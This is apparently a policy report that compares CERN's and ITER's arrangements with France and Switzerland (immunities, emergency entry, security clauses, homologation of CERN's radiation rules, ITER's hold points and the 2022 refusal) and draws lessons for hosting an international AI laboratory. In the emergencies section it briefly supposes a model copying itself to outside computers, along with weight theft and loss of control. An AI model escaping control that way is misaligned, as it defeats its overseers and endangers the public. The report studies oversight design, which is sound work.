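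If a host regulator orders a pause in a training run and the head of training continues it, prosecutors would need a waiver of immunity, because continuing the run is an official act. They might need one even after that person had moved to a private company. The immunity stops a host from threatening researchers with prosecution to influence the laboratory's work, but it also removes a strong personal reason to obey the regulator. Under ITER's agreement, immunities do not reduce the staff's obligation to follow French safety law, although this does not in itself let a court try them.

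An AI agreement could exclude knowingly defying a lawful safety order and lying to an inspector from immunity, just as it would traffic offences. It could also state that staff who tell the regulator about a danger do not breach the rules on archives. No one except perhaps the director would need diplomatic status.

### Private partners and their machines

Companies that guard, clean and maintain CERN's site work under ordinary law and do not benefit from its headquarters agreements, according to the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012). A chipmaker's engineer who installs servers at an AI laboratory would be in the same position.

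The laboratory may be able to change this by appointing the engineer as an "expert". ITER's agreement gives functional immunity to experts who carry out work for the organisation, and ESA's defines experts as people outside its staff whom it appoints for a task. Such immunity is useful for a visiting professor, but a laboratory could also use it to protect a partner company's whole research team. The laboratory's agreement could require the host's consent for experts whom a company still pays.

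Partners' equipment raises a similar problem. A bailiff cannot seize a partner's server inside an inviolable building, but the server still belongs to the partner, whose creditors can seize it once it leaves. Under ESA's definition of a site, equipment that a partner makes available to the agency would itself be inviolable, which might make a chipmaker more willing to lend hardware.

The company might also be tempted to train its own models there. CERN can already lend space to member states, international institutions and bodies with related aims. In letters attached to the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), Switzerland disclaims international responsibility for what these guests do, but this disclaimer gives no one the power to inspect them.

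CERN also promises in those letters not to let people wanted by the courts take refuge on its premises. In an AI agreement, the laboratory could similarly promise not to let a partner run any training on its premises that the law would forbid the partner to run outside them.

### Emergencies and everyday cooperation

The 1955 Swiss agreement has no emergency exception. CERN's 2004 protocol presumes the director-general's consent in a "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action" if there is no practical way to ask. A 2016 agreement between CERN, France and the Conseil fédéral suisse sets out what happens next.

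French and Swiss rescue services can enter CERN on their own initiative after a serious accident, fire or similar event that needs immediate action and endangers people or the host state's security. CERN normally commands the operation. The host state can take command if it believes its own security is at risk, and CERN then supports it with staff and expertise.

ITER's wording also requires a fire or an event "of the same nature". If a model began copying itself to computers outside the laboratory, the director could argue that the clause did not apply. ESA's agreement covers "other emergencies" that call for immediate protective measures, which fits an AI emergency better. But anyone who enters on that basis must leave as soon as the agency asks, so under the same terms the laboratory could end an intervention at any time.

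An AI agreement should define emergencies specific to AI, such as the theft of weights or the loss of control over a model, and let the response team stay until the danger has passed. False alarms would be expensive, but less so than one might expect, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last one.

The team would also need practice, since a fire crew will not know which network cables to disconnect. The 2016 agreement provides for an operating document, written by the three rescue services, that can cover joint exercises and advance visits to the site. The document isn't legally binding, so the services can change it without a new treaty.

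In normal times, the host depends on the laboratory's duty to cooperate. The Swiss agreement lists the administration of justice, police regulations and the prevention of abuse as areas for cooperation. Later agreements add hazards specific to each organisation. ESA's covers explosives and flammable materials, and EMBL's includes the care of animals used in experiments. An AI laboratory's agreement could add model safety, cybersecurity and personal data.

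A general duty to cooperate achieves little on its own because it has no deadlines or penalties. ITER's annex makes the duty specific with tasks such as submitting regular reports and declaring incidents without delay. An AI laboratory could promise to report a serious incident within 24 hours and to send the regulator its test results before each new stage of training.

### The security clause

Under Article 26 of the Swiss agreement, nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its own security. If the government thinks it needs to act, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, so that the two can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. CERN must also help prevent its work from harming Swiss security. Article XXII of the French agreement similarly preserves France's right to protect its security.

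"Nothing" includes the articles on inviolability and seizure, so the host could claim a right to enter the premises or stop a machine without consent. A separate agreement on radiation between CERN, France and the Conseil fédéral suisse (2010) states that the security measures may include asking CERN to suspend its installations. This wording leaves open what happens if CERN refuses. ITER's annex is clearer, because it lets French authorities order the organisation to suspend its installations in an urgent case or when there is a serious and imminent risk.

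The phrase "security of Switzerland" could easily cover an unsafe AI model that helps people attack the power grid. It is harder to apply to a model that mostly defrauds pensioners, or to one that endangers people on another continent. CERN's protocol and EMBL's agreement also mention public order, which would give the host state somewhat more room to act.

A security clause is worth having for an AI laboratory because it works even if the drafters have forgotten something. But it is a poor substitute for a regulator, since the government would have to recognise the danger from outside, with no regular access to the logs and no technical staff who knew the system.

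The other members also have good reason to fear the clause. Under Article 26, the host itself decides whether a measure is necessary, so it could cite national security to enter the building and copy the weights. Few governments would give up the right to defend themselves, so it would be better to keep the clause and limit what the host may do under it. The text could allow the host to disconnect power and networks, require it to inform every member the same day, and forbid it to copy anything. The weights could stay sealed until an arbitrator had reviewed the case.

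### A site in two countries

Under the 1965 convention, Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of CERN's site and French law on the French part, except where CERN's agreements or the convention provide otherwise. Officials normally act only on their own side. In urgent cases, police investigating an offence on one side can make an arrest or seize evidence on the other, but they must hand over the person or evidence to the other country's officers. Rescue services can also cross the border in an emergency.

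The territorial rule was simple to write but almost impossible to apply to some workers. A security guard who patrolled both sides of the border was subject to both French and Swiss law on pay, working hours and holidays, sometimes on the same day. The Swiss government's message describes years of protests and strikes that regularly paralysed CERN's work. CERN asked its host states for a solution in January 2003.

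The negotiators rejected a special labour law for the site, which the unions wanted, because French and Swiss rules differed too much. They also rejected applying the law of each company's home country, since companies could then open an office on whichever side suited them. Under the agreements signed in October 2010, the main conditions of work follow the law of the country where most of the service is likely to take place. CERN determines the country from objective criteria, such as the location of workstations, and announces it before companies bid. The applicable law then stays the same until the contract ends. Labour inspectors from both countries can visit the whole site to check compliance with their own country's law. The change to the 1965 convention took effect in January 2014, eleven years after CERN's request.

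An AI laboratory could face the same problem if it trained one model in data centres in two countries, because each regulator would see only part of the run. The consortium could copy CERN's solution and choose the regulator of the country where most of the computing will take place, and give it the right to inspect every site. The consortium should make this choice before training begins.

But the laboratory should not make that choice alone, although CERN does so for its contractors. Otherwise the laboratory could move a few thousand chips across the border to get the more lenient regulator, much as the negotiators feared companies would move their offices. The two regulators could decide together, or the stricter country's rules could apply throughout.

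Under the 1965 convention, each state takes the security measures it considers necessary and may consult the other. If a training run needs both data centres, either host can halt all of it by acting on its own side. Either government could use this power to protect the public from a dangerous run, but also to put pressure on the other members.

Switzerland has recently proposed another national control, which would apply before construction begins. Under the Conseil fédéral suisse's draft *Ordonnance concernant la procédure d’approbation des plans des constructions et installations* (2024), planned to take effect in 2026, a federal authority would approve CERN's building plans. CERN would have to show how it will handle fires and evacuations, among other things. The authority could check the finished building at CERN's expense and order changes to anything built without approval. Because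 the 1955 agreement is still in force, the authority's inspectors would presumably need CERN's consent to enter.

Planning permission could give the host state a useful control over an AI laboratory, because a large computing cluster needs a lot of electricity and construction. The host could approve a data centre only if it had an emergency disconnection switch and a room where inspectors could test models. The host would lose much of this influence if its agreement copied ESA's, in which France promises to issue all the permits the agency needs, free of charge and without delay.

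## Letting the laboratory write rules that host regulators approve: CERN

CERN writes its own radiation-safety rules, and French and Swiss regulators check that those rules protect people as well as national law would. The three parties set this out in an agreement they signed on 15 November 2010. Under the agreement, the regulators visit regularly and receive extensive documentation, but CERN still decides whether a machine runs.

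The Swiss regulator is the Federal Office of Public Health, known by its French initials, OFSP. The French regulator was the nuclear safety authority, ASN, until January 2025, when it merged with its technical adviser, IRSN, to form ASNR.

### One machine under two sets of rules

Protons in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, cross the French-Swiss border thousands of times a second. Before 2011, each side of the border had different radiation-safety arrangements. On the French side, a 1972 convention covered radiation protection, and a second, signed in July 2000, covered the safety of the LHC and the smaller accelerator that feeds it. On the Swiss side, a 1993 agreement provided for cooperation on radiation protection.

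The French procedure was demanding, as shown by an account of the LHC's review by Roy, a CERN accelerator safety officer (Roy 2007). CERN submitted an 832-page safety report, 135 pages of operating rules, a waste study and an emergency plan. IRSN examined them for ASN, which took more than two years of meetings and about 300 pages of faxes. IRSN then presented its report at a meeting where CERN could contest it, but by then the two sides agreed on all the major points. The Swiss authorities followed the process through what CERN and the French told them.

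Having two frameworks became a practical problem. *Radiation protection and radiation safety*, an article in CERN's staff bulletin, explained that the same job came under a different framework on each side of the border. In a September 2010 paper, CERN told its Council that the installations were technically "a single entity" and needed a single regulatory framework (CERN, 2010).

CERN and the French regulator also gave different accounts of whether national law applied to CERN. Roy told colleagues in 2007 that it did not. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) states that two national legal systems had applied until then. The 2010 agreement made the question much less important, because it uses French and Swiss law as a benchmark for CERN's own rules. In its report on 2025, ASNR describes CERN as "not directly subject" to either country's regulations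 but obliged to follow best practice.

The negotiations took about 18 months. ASN and OFSP represented their governments, so the authorities that would apply the agreement also helped to write it. The agreement took effect on 16 September 2011 and covers all of CERN's present and future installations.

### Homologation

The agreement leaves the main responsibility for safety with CERN, which must draw up rules covering an installation from design to dismantling. CERN submits these rules, and any substantial change to them, to the two regulators for homologation. Article 2 defines homologation as the regulators' written recognition that CERN's rules give guarantees equivalent to those of their own national regulations. The English draft that went to CERN's Council calls it "certification", but the parties signed only a French text.

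Because the test is equivalence, CERN can choose its own methods. During shutdowns, for example, its staff remove many components from the accelerators and must check which have become radioactive. In *Ionising radiation*, a chapter of CERN's environment report, the head of radiation protection describes a quicker check for components from areas where radioactivity is unlikely. CERN developed this check and the host states approved it. A national rule written mainly for hospitals and power stations might have suited this work badly.

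Each regulator compares CERN's rules with its own country's law, so each rule has to satisfy whichever country's law is stricter on that point. But Article 2 requires the regulators to take account of CERN's operating needs and interests, which gives CERN an argument against a stricter rule whenever it would reduce running time.

The regulators also approve CERN's methods for calculating doses. In September 2022 ASN asked IRSN to review the method for stray radiation, which escapes through the shielding while the accelerators run. IRSN (2024) found the method satisfactory. CERN had calculated doses for nearly 80 groups of people near the site, but IRSN wanted it to also consider residents who regularly walk or jog along the site's edge, since radiation could be higher in places far from any house.

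This is ordinary regulatory work, in which an outside expert checks an assumption and finds a gap. The timing is less reassuring, because CERN reports that the host authorities endorsed its dose models in April 2023, eleven months before IRSN gave its opinion on stray radiation. Either the endorsement covered other parts of the method, or the authorities gave it without waiting for IRSN's advice.

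The agreement does not state what happens if the regulators refuse homologation. CERN would presumably revise the rule, but no clause makes an unapproved rule invalid or stops an installation from operating under it.

### Meetings and visits

The three parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting. CERN provides the secretariat and drafts the minutes, which become the formal record of decisions once the others approve them. The regulators use the meetings to tell CERN about important changes in national law and to raise observations and requests. CERN must respond to the observations and requests, but the agreement does not oblige it to do what the regulators ask.

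Each year the regulators propose dates and themes for their visits, and the parties agree on the programme at a meeting. The agreement allows extra visits if circumstances require them, but gives the regulators no right to arrive unannounced. They can bring their own experts, and they send CERN a follow-up letter after each visit.

ASNR and OFSP made two joint visits in 2025. They examined the systems that control access to areas with a radiation risk and checked emergency management, partly through an exercise. ASNR reports that practices were satisfactory. ASN reached the same conclusion after two joint inspections in 2024, one on protecting workers and one on periodic inspections and tests.

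OFSP's *Radioprotection et surveillance de la radioactivité en Suisse* describes one visit in 2024 to two installations where CERN exposes detectors and electronics to a proton beam to test how well they withstand radiation. Inspectors looked at how staff prepare, install and remove the samples, because fairly high radiation remains in these areas. Their conclusions were very positive, and they praised CERN for automating some of the handling.

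ASNR's Lyon office carried out 369 inspections in its region in 2025, including 131 at nuclear power stations (ASNR, 2026). Two visits to CERN is few for a site with about 50 kilometres of accelerator tunnel and 160 experiments (CERN, *Les Rencontres Internationales de la Radioprotection*, 2014). Between visits, the regulators receive quarterly environmental reports from CERN and take readings from their own monitors on the site.

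The public learns less about these visits than about inspections elsewhere. The European Synchrotron in Grenoble is also an accelerator laboratory funded by several countries, but it is a company under French law. ASNR inspected it in May 2025 under the French environmental and public health codes and published the follow-up letter, *Contrôle de la radioprotection et de la protection des sources* (2025). The CERN agreement requires a letter after each visit but does not require anyone to publish it.

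### A new accelerator from design to start-up

Annex 2 of the agreement lists the documents that CERN must provide at each stage of an installation's life. The regulators formally approve all of them except the waste inventory and the annual report.

| Stage | Documents for the installation | Documents for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Impact study and preliminary safety file | For any new installation, updates to the waste study, emergency plan and annual report |
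| Before start-up | Safety file and operating rules | As above |
| After start-up | Definitive safety file and updated rules | As above |
| Normal operation | Safety file and rules, on request | Waste inventory and annual report every year; waste study and emergency plan on request |
| Major modification | Updated safety file and any changed rules beforehand; further updates afterwards | None listed |
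| Dismantling | Impact study, preliminary safety file, and rules for supervision and maintenance | Updated emergency plan |

The Future Circular Collider (FCC), CERN's next large project, would go through the first three stages. It would be a ring about 90 kilometres around, which CERN hopes to build in the 2030s and start up in the mid-2040s. OFSP expects CERN's Council to decide on it in 2028.

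If the Council approves the project, CERN will submit an impact study and a preliminary safety file while engineers are still designing the machine. The regulators and their technical advisers will examine the documents and then discuss them at a three-party meeting. Correcting a mistake at this stage, such as a shielding wall that is too thin, costs far less than rebuilding underground. CERN already showed both regulators the first parts of its radiation studies for the FCC in 2024.

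Before the FCC starts up, CERN will submit a full safety file and operating rules, and will have to answer the regulators' questions and requests. Once the machine is running, CERN will submit a definitive safety file and update its rules. The LHC's file followed a similar sequence under the older French convention. Its first version described the machine as designed, the second as built and the last as operated.

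The procedure has no hold point, a stage that an operator may not pass until the regulator agrees. CERN must provide the safety file before it starts the machine, but the agreement does not require it to wait for homologation. Physicists had been doing experiments for years in EAR1, an area where CERN fires neutrons at samples, when the regulators visited it in 2024 because they were still reviewing its safety file for homologation.

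France regulates its own accelerators more strictly than CERN's. Ganil, a heavy-ion accelerator in Caen, is legally a "basic nuclear installation", so it cannot add a building for new experiments until the government amends its authorisation decree. ASN gave a favourable opinion on the amendment in December 2024. CERN is outside this legal category because of its international status, so it needs no such decree for a new accelerator.

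### Materials, waste and accidents

The regulators have more power over what enters and leaves CERN than over what happens inside. CERN can move radioactive material around its site under its sole responsibility, but to import or export it, CERN needs a permit from the French or Swiss regulator under that country's law. The permit also sets conditions for storing and handling the material. Each regulator takes account of permits the other has issued, so CERN should not have to argue the same case twice.

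CERN must follow European rules on dangerous goods when it transports them on public roads between its sites. The regulators grant it exemptions that those rules allow, and CERN sets out the resulting conditions in a rule that the regulators formally approve.

CERN also depends on its hosts to dispose of its radioactive waste. The three parties approve the disposal routes together and aim to share the waste fairly between France and Switzerland, considering its quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. At the end of 2024, the regulators approved an updated waste study, which lists the waste already on site and forecasts what CERN will produce over the next 20 years.

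Permits and waste routes probably give the regulators their best leverage. A laboratory that could not bring in radioactive sources or send away its waste would eventually have to cut back its work, although that could take years.

After an accident or other significant event, CERN must notify both regulators without delay and refer to the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. The parties agree on the detailed procedure at their meetings. The agreement itself sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for a late report.

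CERN's own dosimetry service measures workers' radiation doses, but the regulators accredit the service, and it sends its results to the two countries' national registers.

CERN also follows some national procedures for other matters. In 2022, for example, it applied to the French regional environment authority about an electrical transformer station (DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, 2022).

### Asking CERN to stop

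Under Article 10, France or Switzerland can ask CERN to suspend its installations as a security measure. The right belongs to the governments, so an inspector who found a serious fault would first have to persuade ministers that it threatened national security. Ministers might well disagree if the fault endangered only twenty technicians.

Article 10 does not oblige CERN to agree. If CERN refused, a government could argue that its security clause allowed it to do more. CERN could contest that, and the parties would first try to settle the dispute amicably. If that failed, the dispute would go to the president of CERN's Council, who could mediate or refer it to the full Council. The last step is arbitration by a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The agreement sets no deadline for any of these steps and does not require CERN to stop the installation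 in the meantime.

Any of the three parties can leave the 2010 agreement by giving three years' notice. The agreement cancelled the earlier arrangements, so after a withdrawal the regulators could rely only on the general duties of cooperation in the older host agreements. A host state that threatened to leave would therefore risk losing much of its own access.

The regulators cannot withhold an operating licence, because CERN does not need one. They also cannot fine CERN or issue it a binding order without its consent. The negotiators could have included such powers, and Roy had pointed out in 2007 that a treaty can provide for penalties. But he also warned that an intergovernmental organisation should never waive its rights, "for example by agreeing to abide by a national licensing scheme", and the agreement is consistent with that advice.

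Both regulators can do much more outside CERN. OFSP can open criminal proceedings against Swiss licence holders, and recent cases involved unlicensed X-ray machines and a lost radioactive source. In 2022, ASN required the Institut Laue-Langevin, an international laboratory with a research reactor in Grenoble, to strengthen a crane against earthquakes. The institute began a long shutdown in July 2024 for this and other safety improvements.

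### Who is responsible inside CERN

CERN's internal organisation matters because no outside authority can order it to fix a problem. Its safety policy makes the director-general ultimately responsible for safety (Delille 2022). A health, safety and environment unit reports directly to the director-general, advises the departments and monitors their work. The head of each group is responsible for the safety of that group's installations, and experiments also have their own safety officers.

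The rules cover everyone on the site, whoever employs them. The main radiation rule is Safety Code F (2006), which covers exposure limits, the classification of areas and the planning of work. Where CERN has no rule, a new experiment's safety requirements come from European directives, international standards, host-state regulations and best practice, according to CERN's *Launch Safety Agreement*.

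None of these people is independent of management. The director-general, who can overrule the safety unit, also has to deliver the physics programme. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues report that the director of accelerators chaired the committee responsible for keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. A director can change a work plan quickly but also has a strong interest in restarting the machine.

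The internal system does find problems. ISOLDE, a CERN facility that makes beams of radioactive atoms, had about 50 safety incidents in ten years (Di Giulio 2025, *ISOLDE*). In 2023 solvent vapour caught fire, and a colleague helped put it out with a jacket. In 2024 someone found a sample of a toxic element in a kitchen, and the team that had used it did not know it was missing. Later that year a safety inspection found that researchers had added fans with exposed 230-volt metal contacts after the official electrical check.

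After a serious incident, the head of the safety unit commissioned a review of the whole decade, which produced 35 recommendations. The annual number of incidents had not fallen, but Di Giulio, from the safety office for experiments, notes that people had become more willing to report them. Most of her examples involve ordinary laboratory hazards, which a visit about radiation could easily miss.

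### Radiation doses

Under Swiss and EU rules, the most exposed category of radiation workers may receive up to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year. CERN has set a lower objective of 3 mSv for its workers, about what people receive each year from natural sources. In 2014, during a long shutdown with a lot of maintenance, one person out of 9,580 exceeded that objective. In 2015, none of the roughly 9,800 people CERN monitored received as much as 2 mSv, and almost nine in ten had a recorded dose of zero.

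Doses outside the site are far smaller. In 2024 no member of the public living near CERN received more than 0.01 mSv, a hundredth of the legal limit of 1 mSv. CERN aims to keep this dose below 0.02 mSv until 2030 while its physics programme grows. That target is looser than the planning limit for public exposure that Forkel-Wirth and colleagues reported in 2016, which was 0.01 mSv.

These figures are CERN's own, but there are good reasons to trust them. CERN tests its computer simulations against readings from monitoring stations, and IRSN considered both the simulations and the positions of the stations satisfactory. The regulators can also compare CERN's results with readings from their own monitors.

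### How much depends on goodwill

When the agreement took effect, ASN wrote in *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011) that the agreement allowed the two regulators to "completely discharge their monitoring functions". There is a reasonable case for this view. The regulators can comment on a machine before it is built, have experts who understand the calculations, and control the permits and waste routes that CERN needs.

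The low doses are weaker evidence that the oversight works than they seem. CERN (2024) points out that it has no nuclear reactors and little fissile material. The stray radiation that reaches its neighbours ends when the beam stops. Doses to people living nearby might have been very small even with much weaker oversight.

Accelerators can still seriously injure the people who work on them. In July 2025 a worker received a harmful radiation dose at a museum research centre in Paris that uses an accelerator to study works of art. Inspectors arrived without warning on 30 July, six days after the event, according to ASNR's *Contrôle de la radioprotection des travailleurs et de l'environnement* (2025). ASNR rated the event at level 3 on the INES scale and required the centre to analyse the causes and plan corrective measures.

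After a similar accident at CERN, the regulators would have to arrange an additional visit. CERN would very likely agree at once. In 2014 it practised for such an emergency with ASN and OFSP, in an exercise that simulated a fire and the explosion of a radioactive target at ISOLDE. But the regulators' access would still depend on CERN's cooperation.

CERN has strong reasons to cooperate. Its own staff receive most of the radiation, and it will need a lot of help from both host states if it wants to dig a 90-kilometre tunnel for the Future Circular Collider. Pausing an accelerator delays experiments but does not let a competitor take CERN's place. An AI laboratory racing against private companies would lose much more by pausing.

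The regulators' accounts of their work at CERN in 2024 and 2025 mention no refusal to homologate a document and no request to suspend an installation, so they don't show what would happen in a serious disagreement. The regulators exercise real oversight by reviewing CERN's rules and methods, but they have weak control over its operations. That is tolerable where the hazard is low, because there is usually time for a long argument.

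Regulators could also give CERN less attention because its hazard is low. Article 11 calls for an approach proportionate to the risk, and OFSP already concentrates its inspections where the danger is greatest. In OFSP's report on 2024, its head of radiation protection, Sébastien Baechler, warned that budget savings could push supervision further towards the highest risks. CERN might then receive fewer inspections just as regulators began to receive the FCC's safety files.

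## Placing the laboratory under the host state's regulator: ITER

ITER has immunities much like CERN's, but it also holds a French nuclear licence and has to follow French nuclear law. CERN instead writes its own safety rules, which the regulators compare with national law. In 2022 the French regulator refused to let ITER start assembling its reactor.

### A promise to obey French law

Under Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), the organisation "shall observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" in seven fields: nuclear safety, licensing, radiation protection, the handling of nuclear substances, the environment, the health and safety of workers and the public, and security against malicious acts. Other French law binds ITER only where the Agreement provides for it or where ITER has accepted it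 in a contract.

Because this promise covers licensing, ITER needs French permission before it can build or operate the plant. Without that requirement, France might have been in the position New York was in with the UN. The treaty makes the director-general responsible for safety and for obtaining the permits. It also forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government. This rule applies "without prejudice to Article 14", so they can obey a French safety order without breaching their duty of independence.

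Grammatico-Vidal explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that ITER became a nuclear operator under French law on the day it applied for its construction licence. From then on it had to comply with all the regulations that apply to French nuclear operators. It was the first international organisation to operate a "basic nuclear installation", the category French law uses for reactors and other major nuclear sites.

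A laboratory with international status can still be placed under its host state's regulator. ITER and CERN are both treaty organisations, but only ITER's founding treaty places it under French nuclear law.

The promise's effect also depends on how the host classifies the activity. Two older fusion machines, JET in Britain and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law, which is less demanding than nuclear law. Similarly, an AI consortium that copied Article 14 would take on its host's AI law, including any gaps. If the host required no licence to train a model, a promise to observe its licensing law would have no effect.

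### From the law to a hold point

France regulates ITER under a 2006 law on nuclear safety and transparency. ITER applied for its licence in 2010 with a preliminary safety report, which went to a public inquiry. The nuclear regulator, ASN, gave its opinion, and the government authorised the installation by decree in November 2012. Changing the installation's legal boundary requires another decree, and ASN's successor, ASNR (2026), gave a favourable opinion on a draft decree in February.

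A year after the first decree, ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013) set detailed technical requirements. For example, ITER must design the plant to produce 700 megawatts of fusion power for at least 100 seconds. ASN received ITER's comments before adopting the requirements. It also consulted the public but received no comments.

Unlike CERN's agreement, the decision set several hold points. They covered pouring the concrete that supports the reactor, building a room for some of the heating equipment, and assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which magnets hold the hot fuel in place. Another applied to a later phase of experiments with hydrogen and helium.

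The first hydrogen-only experiments follow a different rule. ITER has to send ASN a file on the risks and may go ahead if ASN has not commented within a year. If ASN is slow to respond, work therefore stops at a hold point, but these experiments can proceed. Anyone drafting a similar rule has to decide which outcome is safer for each stage.

ASNR inspects the work between these decisions. ITER's annual safety report (2026) records five inspections of the site in 2025, the minimum that the headquarters agreement originally set. In December the inspectors looked into a suspected fraud that ITER itself had detected in the manufacture of some supports. ASNR publishes a letter after each inspection and ITER replies in writing, so the public can learn much more about these visits than about those at CERN.

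Much of the work happens outside France because the members contribute mainly by making components. Each member has a "domestic agency" that places contracts with manufacturers. As the licensed operator, ITER must supervise these manufacturers and their subcontractors. In 2025 its own safety inspectors visited suppliers in Italy, the United States and India, and inspected a Russian institute remotely. French safety requirements therefore apply in a factory in India, although the treaty gives French officials no powers there.

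### The host state and the host party

Grammatico-Vidal reports that Euratom, rather than France, signed the ITER Agreement, so it was unclear whether that signature could commit France to granting immunities. The headquarters agreement removed this doubt, which mattered because French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law.

Responsibility for ITER is divided between Euratom, which is the member, and France, which is the host. Euratom must provide support for the site, and Europe pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost. Every member except Euratom can withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years. The ITER Council, where the members sit, needs Euratom's agreement for any decision related to Article 14, which requires ITER to follow French safety law. The other six members therefore cannot outvote Europe and instruct ITER to ignore that law.

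France makes and enforces that law. It will also take over the plant when the experiments end, along with a fund to pay for dismantling it. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, ITER will then have no further responsibility for the site. This gives France a strong reason to regulate carefully, since it would inherit any contamination it allowed.

Other parts of the French state have an interest in finishing the project. The European Commission chose the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, to provide site support on Euratom's behalf. The regulator therefore has to be independent of its own government as well as of ITER.

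If Japan thought a French requirement was excessive, it could raise the matter with Euratom under the treaty. The two would consult and could then ask for mediation, which should start within 30 days and finish within another 60. Any further step would require both to agree on a procedure. Even if Japan persuaded Euratom, the French regulator would still make the decision. This protects the regulator from pressure, but it leaves members that together pay more than half the construction cost with no vote on the rules.

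### The refusal of January 2022

On 1 February 2021 ITER asked ASN for permission to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, the large vacuum container that surrounds it. ASN had a year to decide. It refused a week before the deadline, in a letter from its president, Bernard Doroszczuk (ASN, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat*, 2022).

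Several of the objections concerned weight. ITER had not finished designing the heavy shielding that would protect workers and the public from radiation, but the concrete slab that would carry it was already in place. ITER's calculations for the building left out recent design changes and a known defect, the slab's separation from some of its earthquake bearings. The calculations also left out a very severe earthquake that ASN wanted ITER to consider, and some combinations of heat and pressure that could occur in an accident.

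ASN had anticipated this problem. When it allowed ITER to pour the concrete under the reactor in 2014, it asked for a complete set of calculations before any equipment went in. In 2022 it decided that ITER had not met this condition.

Other objections concerned radiation. ITER planned to expose the plant to more neutrons over its lifetime than the design limit allowed. Its maps of radiation levels did not show that it could control workers' exposure, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release. Resolving them might require changing the equipment around the reactor, which could again add weight.

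The last problem concerned the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. ITER has to weld it together from nine sectors, and the first two to arrive on site had the wrong dimensions in places. ASN therefore could not be sure that the planned methods for welding the sectors and checking the welds would work.

ASN told ITER to submit a new file with a finished design. It recommended a thorough design review first, preferably with outside experts, and urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse.

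ITER's public response was much milder. A month later, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, described the refusal in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as part of the normal regulatory process. He listed requests for more work on the slab, the radiation maps and the welding, but did not mention the excess neutrons or the recommended design review. He wrote that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule and that ITER aimed to provide the key answers by the middle of the year.

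ASN and ITER also described the hold point differently. Under ASN's decision, assembly starts when ITER puts the first piece of tokamak equipment in place, and the vacuum vessel counts as such equipment. Perrier wrote that the hold point prevented ITER from welding the vessel's first two sectors together, a step "considered irreversible". In May 2022, about four months after the refusal, ITER lowered the first sector into the reactor pit. ASN mentioned this in its report on 2022 without calling it a breach, so it may have accepted ITER's interpretation. Even so, a drafter should define the forbidden step precisely enough that the operator cannot carry out part of it.

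The same report criticised "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including errors in the vessel's dimensions. ASN also reminded ITER to provide information promptly and in full.

### Repairs and a new plan

In 2022 ITER also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the superconducting magnets from heat. Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general that year, acknowledged in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that the sector in the pit had to come out again. ITER could still lift the sector out because it had not been welded to its neighbour. Assembly restarted in September 2024.

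By then ITER had a new plan, Baseline 2024, to demonstrate the plant's safety in stages. It will start with a non-nuclear phase using ordinary hydrogen, then use deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Two phases with deuterium-tritium fuel, which releases the most energy, will follow. According to slides by Becoulet, the first will expose the plant to only about a hundredth of the neutrons planned for its lifetime. ITER will use the results to support its safety case for the second.

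This approach addresses ASN's objections well. ITER no longer has to resolve every uncertainty about full operation from calculations alone, and the regulator can check predictions against measurements while radiation levels are still fairly low. ITER will also weld all nine sectors at the same time, instead of in groups of three as it had planned. Much of the machine will therefore be in place before the step that is hardest to reverse.

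ITER also decided to line the reactor with tungsten because beryllium, its earlier choice, is toxic. The change will make the waste easier to manage, but it requires a new system for coating the wall with boron. The new plan also needs more heating equipment and buildings to house it.

The project is now many years late. The 2016 schedule set the first experiments for December 2025 and work with deuterium and tritium for 2035, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that under the new plan ITER would use only deuterium in 2035. The European Commission puts the cost of the whole programme at about €22 billion, according to ENR.

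It is hard to tell how much of this delay and cost came from the hold point. In ITER's annual report for 2023, the chair of the Council blamed the failure of the 2016 schedule on the pandemic, late components, assembly problems and manufacturing faults, and did not mention the regulator. Perrier had expected ITER to need many more months before it could weld the first two sectors. ITER would probably have found the cracks in that time even if ASN had given permission, so the refusal may have changed the plan more than it delayed the work.

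However, poor relations with the regulator probably did slow the project down. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, lists renewed trust with the regulator among the reforms behind ITER's recent progress.

### ITER and ASNR in 2026

ASN merged with its technical adviser in January 2025 to form ASNR, so the experts who examine ITER's files now work for the authority that decides on them. ASNR's most important recent decision about ITER, *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026), removed the vacuum vessel from the rules on nuclear pressure equipment.

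These rules suited ITER badly. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains that the rules came from experience with conventional reactors, where water pressure is the main load on a vessel. ITER's vessel also contains cooling water, but magnetic forces put far more strain on its walls.

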